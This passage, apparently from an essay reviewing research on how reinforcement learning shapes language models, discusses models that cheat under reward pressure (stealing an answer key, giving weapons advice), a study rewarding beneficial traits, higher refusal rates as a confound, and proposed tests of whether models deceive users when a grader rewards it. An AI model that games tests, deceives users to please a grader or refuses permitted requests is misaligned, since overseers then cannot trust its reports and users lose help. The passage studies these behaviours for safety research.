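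We would expect a model that seeks high scores to steal an answer key. The advice about weapons is harder to explain that way, unless the model treated the person asking as its new grader. It fits better with a general loss of restraint. Anthropic chose the environments to create strong pressure to cheat, so the experiment shows what such pressure can do, but not how often ordinary training has the same result. The problem also occurs outside such experiments. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It is now fixing or removing training environments that encourage misconduct.

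### When good conduct spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tried to produce the opposite effect. They listed 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations in 12 areas, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. They used these conversations for 5 per cent of one model's reinforcement learning and standard tasks for the rest. For a comparison model, they used only standard tasks.

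The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had designed for other purposes. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its results were statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. The tests covered deception, cheating, safety and health, among other things.

The most informative version limited the special conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one set of impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

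The researchers also trained a model on the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original rewards produced significant gains on seven. Exposure to the conversations therefore can't explain those gains. They depended on which behavior was rewarded, as Skinner would have predicted.

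Skinner's theory does not explain why rewarding a model for careful health advice should make it cheat less when it writes programs. Belyaev's fox experiment is a closer match, since he selected for tameness and also got floppy ears. But the fox's biology linked those traits, while the links in a language model probably come from its pretraining. The squirrel argument would have led us to expect a cruder result, such as a habit of adding medical warnings.

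Another possible explanation is that the model simply became more cautious. It refused 23.9 per cent of requests on the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2 per cent, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But among questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

It is harder to rule out that the model had learned to recognise what graders consider good behaviour. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from OpenAI's products in real use, and the model did better on 14 of those. But its average gain there was only 3.6 points, and a model can try to please a grader even outside an artificial test.

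The trained model was also harder to corrupt later. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered its score on the general misalignment test by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. But Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the beneficial rewards from that of reinforcement learning in general.

### Results that would separate the views

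Most of these findings fit more than one comparison. Someone who favours evolution can cite the coin result, someone who favours conditioning can cite the rewards for good conduct, and someone who rejects both can cite the influence of pretraining and architecture. Experiments that change one thing at a time would be more useful.

One experiment would be to repeat Højmark and colleagues' test on the model trained for beneficial traits. Copies of the model would learn that the grader now rewards deception while users still want honesty. If the model remained honest, the training had probably changed more than its beliefs about what earns reward. If it began to deceive people, its earlier good scores would have depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

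Researchers could test Kokotajlo's argument by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with accurate graders and one with graders that sometimes reward wrong answers. If reward-seeking grows only with the faulty graders, scoring mistakes are the cause. If it grows equally with both, reasoning about the grader must help in some other way. Researchers could also test *Physics of RL* by varying the number of environments while keeping the total amount of training fixed, especially if they also measured how well local habits carry over.

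None of this would show whether it matters that training uses gradients. To find out, researchers could train the same starting model with GRPO and with an evolution strategy until both versions earned the same reward, then compare what they do when the grader and users disagree. The evolution strategy would need a large population, so that random drift didn't account for any difference. Researchers could also train a third copy by supervised fine-tuning on successful answers from the GRPO run. If all three pursued the same things, the starting model and the rewarded answers would matter more than the training method. If only the supervised copy differed, the likely cause would be that the other two learned from the consequences of their own attempts. If only the evolved copy differed, we would have a reason to think that selection among whole networks produces different goals.
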